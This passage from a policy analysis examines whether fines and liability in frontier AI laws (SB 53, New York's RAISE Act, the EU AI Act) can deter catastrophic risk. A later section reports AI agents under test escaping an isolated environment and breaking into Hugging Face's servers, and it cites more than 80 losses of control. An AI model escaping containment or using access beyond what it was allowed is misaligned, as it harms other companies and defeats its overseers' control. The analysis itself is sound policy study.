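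A fine far smaller than the harm can deter a breach if the state knows roughly what the company stood to gain. But when the fine is based on the gain, even a small underestimate can make the breach profitable. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a $1,000 precaution that would have prevented $10,000 of harm. If a court bases the fine on the harm and underestimates it by half, the company still pays $5,000 for skipping a $1,000 precaution. If the court instead tries to take away the $1,000 saving but estimates it at $900, the company comes out $100 ahead by breaking the rule. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that harm is generally the better basis.

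### What one precaution is worth

Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance that the example developer's model causes a pandemic-scale event from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. To work out what the developer would pay for it, assume that:

- investigators always trace the event to the developer;
- the developer has no insurance and pays up to the limit of what it owns;
- its managers know the true probabilities and care only about the average financial result.

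The precaution removes a 1-in-2,000 chance of the event each year, so it is worth 1/2,000 of whatever the event would cost.

| | Loss if the event happens | Value of the precaution per year |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $5 billion |
| Developer that can lose everything it owns | $500 billion | $250 million |
| Developer whose only sanction is a $1 million fine | $1 million | $500 |

If the precaution costs $100 million a year, society gets $50 of benefit for every dollar spent. A developer that could lose everything would pay for it, but one that faced only California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the precaution's benefit falls to $125 million for the first developer and $250 for the second, while the benefit to society stays the same.

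Because the developer's wealth is limited, the precaution is worth only one-twentieth as much to it as to society. Capping the penalty at $1 million divides that value by a further 500,000. The cap is the much bigger problem in this comparison, and a legislature can change it. Real developers would also face lawsuits and lose customers after a pandemic, so few would be as indifferent as the developer in the last row.

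The figure of $250 million assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for the event even if it took the precaution. A negligence rule gives the developer a stronger incentive to take it. If courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing, so it avoids the whole 0.1 percent chance of losing $500 billion, which is worth $500 million a year. Shavell shows that for this reason a company may take full care under negligence even when its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause. But this works only if courts know what reasonable care is, which is still largely unsettled for AI.

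### Fining the breach instead of the disaster

The state can fine a company for creating a risk, without waiting for a disaster. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank, and the state can fine it either for using the tank or for a spill. Both fines can deter equally well in principle, but the fine for the tank can be much smaller because it has to match only the expected harm.

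In the example above, skipping the precaution adds $5 billion a year to expected harm. If inspectors catch half of the developers that skip it, the right fine is $10 billion. That is a fifth of the example developer's yearly revenue and 2 percent of its worth. A fine imposed after the pandemic, with the same chance of detection, would have to be $20 trillion. The developer could pay the $10 billion, and the threat of that fine would make it take any version of the precaution that cost less than $5 billion a year.

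This approach is still limited by what the developer can pay. At the same rate of detection, a breach that added 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a pandemic-scale event would call for a $500 billion fine, which is everything the example developer is worth. A breach that added more risk would call for a fine larger than that.

The main difficulty is estimating the expected harm, which Polinsky and Shavell note can be harder than measuring harm that has already happened. Fines based on the outbreak forecasts described earlier could differ 200-fold. An American court might also find a $10 billion fine excessive when nobody was hurt. Compulsory insurance and punitive damages need similar estimates.

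### What frontier developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company, would bankrupt the leading AI companies. This is a modest test because $20 billion covers only about 1,400 deaths at $14.2 million per death, and is a fifth of the harm from the large disaster.

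Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, passed easily, since each had yearly revenue and net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller startups such as Imbue, Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. Trout noted that such companies consist largely of software and skilled people, and that the people can leave. California, where many of these people work, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival.

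OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Neither was likely to have $20 billion available, so each would have had to persuade investors to put in more money just after a disaster. Trout thought xAI was safer because it controlled a huge supercomputer and had the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest person. But limited liability means that Musk would not have had to pay the company's debts, so the value of his backing depended on how much he chose to contribute.

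The table sets the companies' values in 2025, as Trout gives them, against the three example events.

| | Value in 2025 | Threshold event ($1 billion) | Large disaster ($100 billion) | Pandemic-scale event ($10 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Low trillions each | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | Yes | Only if investors stayed | No |
| xAI | $80 billion | Probably | No | No |
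| Anthropic | $60 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | $6 billion | Doubtful | No | No |

The column for the large disaster is the most likely to have changed, since Anthropic would only have needed to double in value to be worth more than $100 billion. The last column is much less likely to have changed, because to be worth $10 trillion, OpenAI would have to be 33 times as valuable as it was in March 2025, and Anthropic 167 times.

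Growing revenue does not necessarily make a company better able to pay a fine. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that it was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026, the same as the example developer's. But The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. A company losing money at that rate would have to pay a large fine with its investors' money.

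A valuation also overstates what the state or the victims could collect after a catastrophe, because so much of it is expected profit. In early 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its most recent annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. The prospect of losing that value would still deter shareholders.

Trout, who had earlier argued the opposite, concluded that inability to pay is not the industry's most serious problem. That is reasonable for a $20 billion liability but not for the pandemic-scale event, which is 500 times larger. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that a developer that killed a million people would go bankrupt and most of the damage would go unpaid.

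### Fear of ruin and cheap precautions

A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause may still take enough care if it has enough to lose from bankruptcy. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a bankrupt firm loses its future profits as well as its current assets. In this model, a firm can take even more care than society needs when an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy.

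This adds less than it seems to for the example developer, because the $500 billion that investors think it is worth already includes its expected profits. Its managers might still value its survival more highly than investors do, perhaps because their reputations depend on it or because they believe their work will change history. How much more they would have to value it depends on the cost of the precaution. Dividing the cost by the reduction in risk gives these results for the precaution above:

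| Yearly cost of the precaution | How highly managers must value the company's survival |
|---|---|
| $100 million | $200 billion |
| $1 billion | $2 trillion |
| $5 billion | $10 trillion |

An ordinary wish to stay in business is enough at $100 million, but at $1 billion the managers would have to value the company at four times what investors do. A founder with a sense of mission might value it that highly, but a legislator would be unwise to count on it.

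Some important precautions may well be cheap enough, such as the safeguards in the 2025 biosecurity survey. If the example developer could achieve the safeguards' full 0.85-percentage-point reduction in yearly risk on its own, and would lose everything in an epidemic, it should be willing to pay up to $4.25 billion a year for them, or 8.5 percent of its revenue. That would buy a great deal of filtering and customer screening. The benefit to society would be about $12 billion a year, only about three times the most the developer should be willing to pay. The gap is this small because an epidemic at the bottom of the survey's range does much less harm than the pandemic-scale event, so the loss is closer to what the company can pay.

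Delaying a release is a more expensive precaution. Weil told Filan that a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance that releasing a model would cause human extinction should wait, perhaps six months, until researchers have better tools for understanding it. Suppose the wait would cost the example developer $5 billion, a tenth of a year's revenue. If the developer stood to lose $500 billion, the wait would make financial sense for it only if waiting removed at least a 1 percent chance of ruin, which is 10,000 times the risk Weil had in mind. The earlier calculation valued that risk of extinction at about $116 billion, so for society the wait would clearly be worth $5 billion.

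### Managers who are racing or overconfident

In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm that is more likely to fail commercially than to be ruined by an accident takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict, because spending money on safety brings commercial failure closer. Trout thinks many AI startups are in this position, spending their cash quickly and more afraid of rivals than of lawsuits. As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. These cases suggest that developers put other priorities ahead of safety, but they don't show that fear of commercial failure was the reason.

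Suppose the example developer's managers believe that stopping to take the precaution would add 10 percentage points to the chance that a rival puts them out of business. Taking it would then mean an expected loss of $50 billion, against a saving of $250 million. Raising the fine for a pandemic would not help, because a pandemic and going out of business would each cost them $500 billion, so they would only be comparing a 10 percent chance with a 0.05 percent chance.

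Even the $10 billion fine for skipping the precaution would not outweigh a fear of that size for one developer acting alone. The fine could work if every serious rival faced the same fine and the same inspectors, because a developer that expected its rivals to stop for the precaution would have much less reason to fear falling behind. A fine in one country would do little about a race with developers in another.

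Overconfidence is a separate problem. Trout describes a version of the winner's curse, in which the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates their dangers. If the example developer's managers believe the risk is a tenth of its true size, the precaution is worth $25 million to them instead of $250 million. The state can't correct for this by making the fine for a pandemic ten times larger, since that fine already takes everything the company has. A fine for the breach avoids the problem because its size depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk. It can deter even managers who see no danger, as long as they expect inspectors to catch the breach.

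The employee who makes the decision may also have very different interests from the company. Coffee imagines a middle manager with a 50 percent chance of being sacked for missing a profit target and a 40 percent chance of being caught after breaking the law to meet it. The manager may find breaking the law attractive even when it is a terrible bet for the company. Engineers can also become so devoted to a project that they suppress bad safety findings. Economists reply that a company with enough to lose will police its own staff. Coffee accepts this in theory but thinks that some misconduct is easy to hide even from the company, and that a company the state can't punish enough won't look very hard. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that punitive damages often fall on a company's shareholders and customers and leave the guilty employees no worse off.

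### When a fine is too high

A fine can also deter work that does more good than harm. Suppose that releasing a model would earn the example developer $3 billion and expose the public to $1 billion of expected harm. If the developer expects to pay $1 billion, it releases the model and society is $2 billion better off. If it expects to pay $5 billion, it withholds the model and society loses that $2 billion gain. The loss could be larger, because the developer's earnings capture only part of the benefit to users.

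In a brief that Shavell and Polinsky co-wrote for *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the Cato Institute opposes raising punitive damages just because a company is large or rich. It argues that companies of any size generally have enough reason to take care when the damages equal the harm. This argument is sound for the threshold event, where the example developer could pay for the harm many times over, but it fails for the pandemic-scale event, because no court could collect damages equal to the harm.

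Mistakes by courts make excessive deterrence more likely. With the error rates used earlier, a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly paying a $2.9 billion fine, an expected cost of $143 million. Some developers might respond by leaving the business. Others might take precautions of little value just so that no judge could fault them. Overestimating risk has a similar effect. If the true chance of an outbreak is at the bottom of the forecasters' 200-fold range and the regulator uses the top, the developer pays 200 times too much.

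A very large fine is much less likely to deter useful work when a company can avoid it by obeying a clear rule. Polinsky and Shavell show that if the state fines only those at fault, a fine larger than the harm need not deter useful activity, since a company that meets the standard pays nothing. If the law required a specific safety test that cost $100 million, a $50 billion fine for skipping it would lead developers to run the test. The same fine for failing to act "responsibly" could scare them away from valuable work, because they couldn't be sure what would satisfy a judge. A clear but badly chosen rule is also harmful, because a very high fine will make developers obey it even when doing so costs far more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

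Even with clear rules, setting every fine at the maximum would be a mistake. If filing a report late and releasing a dangerous model both cost a company everything it owns, a company that has missed the deadline has nothing more to lose by releasing the model. The solution, which economists call marginal deterrence, is to keep heavier penalties for worse acts. After a $10 billion fine for skipping a precaution, the example developer would still have about $490 billion to lose.

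## Comparing the fines in AI law with the harm

The largest fine in any American law written for frontier developers is $3 million, for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The $10 billion fine calculated above for skipping one precaution is more than 3,000 times as large. California's maximum is $1 million. The European Union's maximum can be much higher because it rises with a company's revenue.

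### What the laws allow

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30 percent | A violation that causes death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false statement about risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking the company's own safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
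| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Violating similar duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | Violating similar duties, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the Act's duties intentionally or through negligence, or refusing regulators information or access | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
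| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order | Violating duties on publication, reporting, audits and independent checks | Federal bill, sent to House committees in July 2026 |

California's first attempt, SB 1047, capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the fine for a repeat violation at 30%. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls these percentages steep. The bill mainly covered models with more than $100 million of training compute, so the caps for those models were at least $10 million and $30 million. Unlike the laws that followed, it allowed these fines only for violations that had hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat.

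After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, wrote the narrower SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that legislators responded to the bill's opponents by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raising the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill but said it "does a little, not enough," according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

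New York also lowered its fines. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendment in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million, as Gluck notes. New York also charges $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without filing a statement of who owns the company. Illinois copied the $1 million and $3 million maximums, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states coordinated their laws intentionally. CSIS found that, more broadly, the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing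 industry practice became law.

Congress is considering larger fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the federal government or participating states could seek fines for each day a violation lasts. Another bill, the draft Great American AI Act, also has daily fines, of up to $1 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

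The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the systemic risks their models create, so the Commission can fine them for leaving a danger in place as well as for failing to disclose it.

The next table compares these maximums with the example developer's revenue and the three example events. Each row counts one violation. The SB 1047 rows assume a model whose training compute cost $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act rows assume a violation that lasts a year and an emergency order that the developer ignores for 90 days, the longest a final order can last without renewal.

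| Maximum fine | Time to earn it | Share of threshold event | Share of large disaster | Share of pandemic-scale event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation in New York or Illinois: $1 million | 10 minutes | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| Repeat violation in New York or Illinois: $3 million | 32 minutes | 0.3% | 0.003% | 0.00003% |
| SB 53 in draft, or RAISE as first passed: $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
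| RAISE as first passed, repeat violation: $30 million | 5 hours | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| SB 1047, first violation: $100 million | 18 hours | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| SB 1047, repeat violation: $300 million | 2 days | 30% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| FRONTIER Act, one year: $365 million | 3 days | 37% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order: $900 million | 7 days | 90% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| EU AI Act: $1.5 billion | 11 days | 150% | 1.5% | 0.015% |

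Only the European fine exceeds the harm from the threshold event, and no fine reaches 2 percent of the harm from the large disaster. Restoring the figures that California and New York cut would multiply their fines by ten, but the fine for a first violation would still be less than two hours' revenue.

### How each maximum grows

When a law sets fines per violation, the total depends on how a court counts violations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not specify whether a company that leaves its safety framework unpublished for a year has committed one violation or several. A judge would have to find 1,000 violations before the fines could match the harm from a threshold event, and 10 million before they could match the harm from a pandemic-scale event.

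SB 53 allows fines only against large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. A startup that trains a very dangerous model could ignore the reporting rule without risking the $1 million fine.

Daily fines grow the longer a violation lasts, which suits violations that a company can stop. A developer that refuses to hire an auditor owes more each day until it hires one. Daily fines also partly make up for slow detection, because a violation that stays hidden for a year costs 365 times as much as one that inspectors find on the first day. But they are a weak penalty for a single reckless act. If the example developer released a model without a required assessment and a disaster followed the next day, it might owe only a few million dollars.

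Even a fine of $10 million a day may be too little to make a company obey an emergency order. The example developer takes in about $137 million a day. If one model brought in half of that, keeping it running against orders would bring in about $68 million a day in revenue, compared with the $10 million fine. The FRONTIER Act also makes willful violations a crime, which would probably worry the managers more than the fine.

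The maximum European fine grows with turnover. At 3 percent, it is $111 million for a company with OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, and $1.5 billion for the example developer. This keeps the fine noticeable to a large company, and legislators do not have to revise it as the industry grows. But the Commission uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A developer with hardly any sales could train a model capable of enabling a pandemic, and its maximum fine would be €15 million.

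SB 1047's fine would have grown with the cost of training, which tracks a model's capabilities more closely than the company's sales do. But the fine would have shrunk as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. The state laws have a related weakness, because they define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes any model trained with fewer, however dangerous it is.

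None of these formulas depends on the number of deaths. SB 53 requires courts to consider the severity of the violation, but only within the $1 million limit.

### Fines for silence, damages for harm

Comparing a $1 million fine with a $10 trillion pandemic may seem unfair, because most of these laws fine a company for failing to publish a document or report an incident, not for killing people, and victims can still sue for damages. Under the text of California's SB 53, the law's duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies. Gluck notes that New York's law gives victims no right to sue over a violation of the law itself, but they could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

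Supporters of SB 53 value it mainly for the information it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Later policies can use better evidence as a result. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

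This is a good reason not to compare the fine with the whole harm. The better comparison is with the expected harm from the violation, as in the earlier example of fining a company for using a substandard tank. If the example developer is sure to pay, a $1 million fine matches a violation that adds:

- a 1-in-1,000 chance of the threshold event;
- a 1-in-100,000 chance of the large disaster;
- a 1-in-10-million chance of the pandemic-scale event.

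A missing page in a transparency report might well add less risk than that, but skipping a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could easily add more. The European maximum of $1.5 billion equals the expected harm from a 1-in-67 chance of the large disaster or about a 1-in-6,700 chance of the pandemic-scale event, so it could be adequate for many serious violations. It would still be too small a fine for skipping the precaution in the previous section, which removed a 1-in-2,000 chance of a pandemic.

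A smaller fine may still be enough if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Publishing a framework that already exists costs very little, so $1 million is probably enough to get it published. Reporting bad news can cost much more. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost $5 billion, or about $1.1 million an hour. If reporting an incident would delay a release by more than an hour, that developer would save money by hiding the incident and paying the fine. Its managers might still report it out of conscience, or because they feared the scandal if a colleague exposed them.

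Damages make up for a small fine only when the developer can afford to pay them, as it can for the threshold event. Transparency rules may help victims win those damages. If a developer published a promise to run a safety test and then skipped it, victims can use that as evidence of carelessness. Some of the other evidence would be in incident reports held by the state, but SB 53 exempts those reports from California's public records law.

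A fine for creating the risk would have to provide most of the incentive to prevent the pandemic-scale event, but California caps that fine at $1 million. Damages also don't penalize a violation that happens to hurt nobody.

One of SB 53's triggers does concern safety itself. A large developer owes a fine if it breaks its framework, which could include skipping a safety test. But the developer writes the framework, and Gluck points out that neither California nor New York requires any particular test, so a developer can avoid the fine by promising less. If legislators raised the fine to $10 billion and changed nothing else, developers would have a strong reason to replace clear commitments with vague ones. A larger fine would therefore need to come with rules that developers do not write themselves.

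A dispute from early 2026 shows how the wording matters. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without required safeguards. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework at the time required safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods. If a court had rejected that reading and found one violation, OpenAI would have owed at most $1 million.

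The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model. Many violations would leave no such public evidence. ARI criticises SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If these exposed one violation in ten, a developer would pay an average of $100,000 per violation, or about a minute's revenue for the example developer.

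Illinois tries to raise the chance of detection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and give it unredacted documents. They cannot make the auditor's pay depend on its findings. The FRONTIER Act would add a government-licensed verifier for the very largest developers, with access to records at any time. If such checks raised the chance of detection from one in ten to nine in ten, they would strengthen deterrence as much as a ninefold increase in the fine.

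### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had no instructions to attack the company. OpenAI announced the intrusion on July 21 and called it unprecedented (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes a few days later (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

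The intrusion was a near miss that did far less than $1 billion of damage, but it showed that a developer could lose control of agents capable of attacking other companies. SB 53, which was partly meant to make developers report such dangers, had been in force for more than six months. But the state concluded that the intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had disclosed the intrusion voluntarily.

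The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the only kind that a developer must report. The California Legislature listed four:

1. someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
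4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody cannot meet the first or third definition, and the second requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage. The fourth comes closest, but an agent that escapes from a test environment has not necessarily deceived anyone, and the state would also have to show that the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

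Legislators created much of this gap. The Assembly Committee's list of changes to the bill includes cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowing some types of incident to those that actually result in harm. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the narrower definition mattered far more than the lower fine, because without a duty to report, OpenAI would have owed nothing for staying silent, whatever the maximum.

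SB 1047 would probably have covered the intrusion. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not the harm occurred. According to Pho, Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. New York and Illinois have the same four definitions as California, so the gap will exist in three states from January 2027. The FRONTIER Act might close it, since the summary from Representative Trahan's office lists loss of control as an incident without mentioning injury.

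In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to watch for behaviour that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. The changes would widen the law's coverage without changing the size of the fine. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

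### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion and other incidents. He relied on older, general laws, including the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the public. In his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

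The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state also says OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

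OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical report it had published, an independent report it had commissioned, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for finding and disclosing misaligned behaviour. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which conflicts with the state's account of the subpoenas. The state still has to prove its allegations. Other companies had similar escapes, which suggests that a penalty on OpenAI alone would leave much of the danger in place, but does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

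Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, the surrender of profits from the risky practices, and court orders that change how OpenAI works. The example developer earns $2,500 in less than two seconds. But penalties under general consumer laws can add up to very large totals because a court may find a great many violations. The Institute for Legal Reform (2020), a business lobby, complained that lawyers for the states creatively multiply maximum penalties of $1,000 to $50,000, even when nobody was misled or harmed.

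California courts have accepted this kind of multiplication. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted violations by how often the company had circulated misleading material. The appeals court upheld roughly 240,000 violations.

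| How a court might count OpenAI's violations | Number | Total at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| One for each alleged loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Enough to equal one maximum fine under SB 53 | 400 | $1 million |
| As many as survived in the Johnson & Johnson case | 240,000 | $600 million |
| One for each of 10 million misled users (hypothetical) | 10 million | $25 billion |

The highest total is 125,000 times the lowest, so the method of counting violations matters much more than the $2,500. The count also has little to do with how dangerous the conduct was. A misleading sentence on a popular website could count as millions of violations, while an unsafe test that nearly caused a disaster could count as one. Bonta's claim that OpenAI deceived the public may therefore lead to larger penalties than the claim that it tested models recklessly.

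Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm from ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, fines for 100,000 violations would equal the harm from a threshold event, compared with 400,000 violations at California's rate.

If a court ordered OpenAI to surrender its profits from unsafe testing, OpenAI could owe more than the penalties or nothing at all. The court would have to decide which profits came from the testing, although testing earns no money directly. OpenAI as a whole was losing money in the third quarter of 2026. The state could argue that quicker, cheaper testing let OpenAI earn revenue from later models sooner, but it would need to estimate how much.

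The court-ordered changes may be the most valuable part of the case. An order to test dangerous models only in a secure environment would reduce the risk directly, and the state would not need to estimate the harm in dollars. A judge could grant the order even if the penalties came to only $200,000.

The case also shows that SB 53's limit does not cap everything a developer might pay the state. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. It would preserve generally applicable laws, though, so a suit like Bonta's could probably still go ahead if Congress passed the act.

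### How high the constitution lets a fine go

Much larger fines would have to satisfy the Excessive Fines Clause of the Eighth Amendment, which bars grossly disproportional fines and has bound the states as well as the federal government since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). The clause does not apply to punitive damages in private lawsuits, which have separate constitutional limits.

The reasoning in *Bajakajian*, the case about undeclared cash, poses a problem for laws like SB 53, because the offence in that case was a failure to report. The money was lawful and could legally be taken abroad. The Court said the government had lost only the information that the money was leaving the country. It also noted that the sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of no more than $5,000. A developer facing a $10 billion fine for an unfiled incident report could make a very similar argument.

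The developer's argument would be weaker than Bajakajian's in one respect, because a prompt report about an escaped AI agent could let other companies defend themselves, whereas Bajakajian's information would have protected nobody. The Court also said that judgments about the right punishment belong in the first instance to the legislature. A legislature could therefore make the fine easier to defend by explaining in the statute why failing to report is dangerous, though the decision in *Jouppi*, the pending case about the plane carrying beer, may settle how much weight that general danger carries.

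California's courts weigh four factors, which the state's supreme court set out in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005): the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay. Considering ability to pay favours large fines on rich companies. The $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson survived a challenge under the clause partly because it was less than half of 1 percent of the company's net worth. Half of 1 percent of the example developer's worth is $2.5 billion. Courts do not apply a fixed percentage, but the comparison suggests that a serious violation could support a fine hundreds of times larger than SB 53's maximum.

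Low fines in the first AI laws could make higher fines harder to defend later. If California, New York and Illinois all set the maximum for a first violation at $1 million, a developer could cite those limits as evidence that a $1 billion fine elsewhere is excessive.

Courts reviewing daily fines must also decide whether to judge each day's fine or the total. Colorado's supreme court decided in 2019 that judges should assess each daily fine separately. The case involved Dami Hospitality, a motel operator that the state had fined a total of $841,200 for letting its workers' compensation insurance lapse for years. Federal courts don't have to follow that decision, but one that did would review a year of fines under the FRONTIER Act by asking whether $1 million is excessive for one day's violation. The fines would pass that test much more easily than if the court asked whether $365 million is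 excessive for the whole year.

EU law requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and Article 101 of the AI Act repeats this phrase. It comes from a 1989 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice faulted Greece for failing to punish a fraud involving imported maize. A fine can therefore be unlawful if it is too small to deter or if it is too large. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

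The principle of proportionality has still allowed large fines in Europe. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld €4.1 billion of a €4.3 billion antitrust fine on Google, under rules that allow fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. The upheld amount is about three times the maximum fine the Commission could impose on the example developer under Article 101. For a serious violation, the AI Act's 3 percent limit would probably keep the fine well below what proportionality would allow.

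## What happened after earlier corporate disasters

No frontier developer has yet had to pay for a catastrophe, so the evidence on what companies pay, and on whether paying changes them, comes from older industries. Five disasters cover a wide range of outcomes:

- In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over the city at night. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant.
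- In April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and leaked oil for nearly three months.
- In July 2013, an unattended train of crude oil rolled downhill and exploded in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. A small railway, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic (MMA), had parked it there with too few brakes on.
- In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a flight-control system repeatedly forced their noses down.
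- In November 2018, a worn part on a Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) power line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise, California.

In the table, fines include civil penalties. Boeing's total also includes the cost of compensating airlines and disrupting its own production.

| | Harm | Fines | Total cost | The company's fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | 5,295 deaths by official count, over 550,000 injuries | About $11,000 | $470 million | Union Carbide survived, and Dow Chemical bought it in 2001 |
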